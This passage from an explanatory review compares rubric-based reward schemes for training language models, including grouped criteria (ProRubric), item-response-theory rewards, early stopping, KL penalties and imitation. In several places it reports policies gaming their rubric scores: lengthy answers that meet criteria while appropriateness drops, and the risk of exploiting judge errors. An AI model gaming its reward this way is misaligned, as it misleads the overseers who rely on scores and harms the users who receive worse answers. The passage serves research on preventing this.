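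The reward adds up the groups, so easy points can still offset an essential failure. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can earn the other 174 points and score 0.75. The paper acknowledges that ProRubric reduces the number of things that can offset each other but doesn't eliminate offsetting.

Grouping also changes what the policy has a reason to learn. If it meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, a small improvement on one criterion is worth

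$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose the corneal check, the complications and the avoidance of false promises form one group, worth 2.6 of the 3.6 points. If the policy meets each of the other two criteria 90% of the time, making the check 10 percentage points more likely raises the expected reward by 0.058. If it meets them only 20% of the time, the same improvement raises the reward by 0.003. Under the weighted sum, the increase is 0.028 in both cases. Grouping therefore rewards progress on one criterion more than the weighted sum does when the policy usually meets the others, but much less when it usually fails them. This could slow down a policy that starts out failing most of the criteria.

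In the extreme case, with every criterion in one group, the answers within about two-thirds of the sampled sets got identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness still reached 36.9, but coverage was 33.5 instead of 35.0. A version that gave each group partial credit scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, so the strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. In all the successful versions, no criterion is rewarded separately.

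Rewriting the groups helped more in science than in medicine. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost, while the methods that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2. In medicine, ProRubric scored 20.3 when GPT-5.6-luna was the judge, slightly below the groups that kept the original wording. That result matters because DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and judged the results in the main comparison, although using groups written by a different model changed ProRubric's score by less than two points.

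Even with ProRubric, the policy's appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters compared with 3,000. The method also loses some breadth. It scored 61.1 on ResearchQA, which rewards covering a whole research topic, while the weighted sum scored 62.9.

### Treating criteria as evidence of one quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. *Item response theory* treats each exam question as a clue to a student's ability, which nobody can observe directly. Here, each criterion is a clue to an answer's overall quality, $z$. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

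$$P_j(z) = \Phi\bigl(a_j(z - b_j)\bigr)$$

where

- $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1;
- $b_j$ is the criterion's *difficulty*, the quality at which half of answers meet it;
- $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the probability rises with quality.

The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \Bigl( G_j \ln P_j(z) + (1-G_j)\ln\bigl(1-P_j(z)\bigr)\Bigr) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

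$G_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The last term expresses the assumption that most answers have a quality near 0, and $\sigma_z$ sets how far qualities usually spread. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. After each training step, it adjusts its predictions to fit the latest verdicts.

A verdict counts for more if it is more informative about quality. Nearly every answer to the eye surgery question mentions glasses, so meeting that criterion reveals little, while failing it would be a bad sign. If an answer has only a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, success pushes the estimated quality up nine times as strongly as failure pushes it down. On average, a criterion is most informative when the chance is 50%, and doubling its discrimination makes it up to four times as informative. Yazdani and colleagues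 prove that, if the model is right, no other way of combining the verdicts into one number detects small differences in quality more reliably.

Qwen3.5-4B, trained with this reward on four sets of prompts, met 75.1% of the criteria on average, compared with 73.4% when trained using ordinary GRPO with the weighted sum. Of two other models, one scored 0.2 points lower than with GRPO and the other 0.1 points higher. The evidence for better answers is weak, because each setting had only one training run and because the share of criteria met also rose in both earlier studies while other judges found the answers worse. Encouragingly, the median answer was shorter than with GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

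The time savings are clearer. The model can pick the most informative criteria and skip the rest. With about half the criteria, the policy scored within 0.1 points of GRPO with all of them. In medicine and science, this halved judging time and shortened each training step by about a quarter.

The method also made the reward less sensitive to some errors by the judge. When the researchers corrupted the verdicts on a subset of criteria, the method preserved the correct credits better than the simple share of criteria met. But when they made the judge more lenient towards long answers, the simple share did slightly better. This is a weakness because rubric training tends to produce long answers.

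#### Criteria that pull in different directions

The model assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. Suppose one criterion requires all the treatment options and another requires fewer than 200 words. Answers that meet one tend to fail the other, so no single quality can explain both results. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a model with several qualities could handle such conflicts.

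An essential criterion can also be only weakly correlated with the others. For example, many thorough answers might omit the corneal check while many brief ones include it. Including the check would then indicate almost nothing about an answer's general quality, so the model would tend to give the criterion a low discrimination. The designer can't correct this by raising the criterion's weight, because the formula for $\hat{z}$ doesn't contain the rubric's weights.

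The next table applies each rule to the two answers from the start of this section. The overall marks are invented. For the item-response scores, every criterion has difficulty 0, and $\sigma_z$ is 1.

| Rule | Short answer with the check | Long answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two groups (safety; costs and recovery) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| One group for the whole list | 0 | 0 |
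| One overall mark from a judge | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Item response, check has discrimination 2 and the rest 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Item response, check has discrimination 0.2 and the rest 1 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

Item-response scores aren't shares of the available points, so they can only be compared within a row. In the fifth row, failing the highly informative check exactly cancels passing the other four criteria. In the last row, the same verdicts give the long, unsafe answer a large lead. Grouping the criteria avoids this, but only if someone puts the check in a group with enough weight.

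### Weighing the remedies

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for undeserved credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, using one also reduced the drop in overall ratings from judges without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But those judges still usually preferred the untrained model, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini. A cheaper option is to judge each criterion in a separate call, as *Autorubric* does. In Mahmoud and colleagues' check on medical answers, this changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

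Another option is to stop training before the policy gets worse, which requires knowing when that happens. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\bigr] \text{ per token}$$

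This is normally negative and gets closer to zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method works because the policy could already follow a rubric it was shown. When shown the rubric, even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice what training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric.

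The signal tracks how well answers fit the rubric, so it can't measure what the rubric leaves out. Answers may also get worse before early stopping takes effect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained on the weighted sum lost 20 points of appropriateness in the first 50 steps, compared with about five points with ProRubric.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point, as Christiano had suggested for other judges, works but limits learning. With a strong KL penalty, the weighted sum kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4. ProRubric with a moderate penalty scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. This run kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness, but only about half of the coverage gain that ProRubric made without a penalty.

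Designers can also add the missing criterion to the rubric. The researchers added one to every list, requiring the answer to address the question, stay on topic and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, from 36.7 to 44.1 with one overall mark, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage didn't fall with the weighted sum or ProRubric. Adding the criterion therefore helped about as much as changing the weighted sum, and doing both gave most of the two gains combined.

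The new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria, so the test favours it. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, and considered 52% of those verdicts unjustified. A policy trained for longer might learn to exploit such errors.

Imitation produced the best appropriateness score in the study. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to copy existing answers, each chosen by a rubric as the best of six. Its appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and its overall HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. Using a rubric only to choose among six finished answers gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit the rubric's flaws than 300 steps of training on its scores. But imitation needs good answers to copy,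 and it lowered the model's score on a test of medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's score hardly changed.
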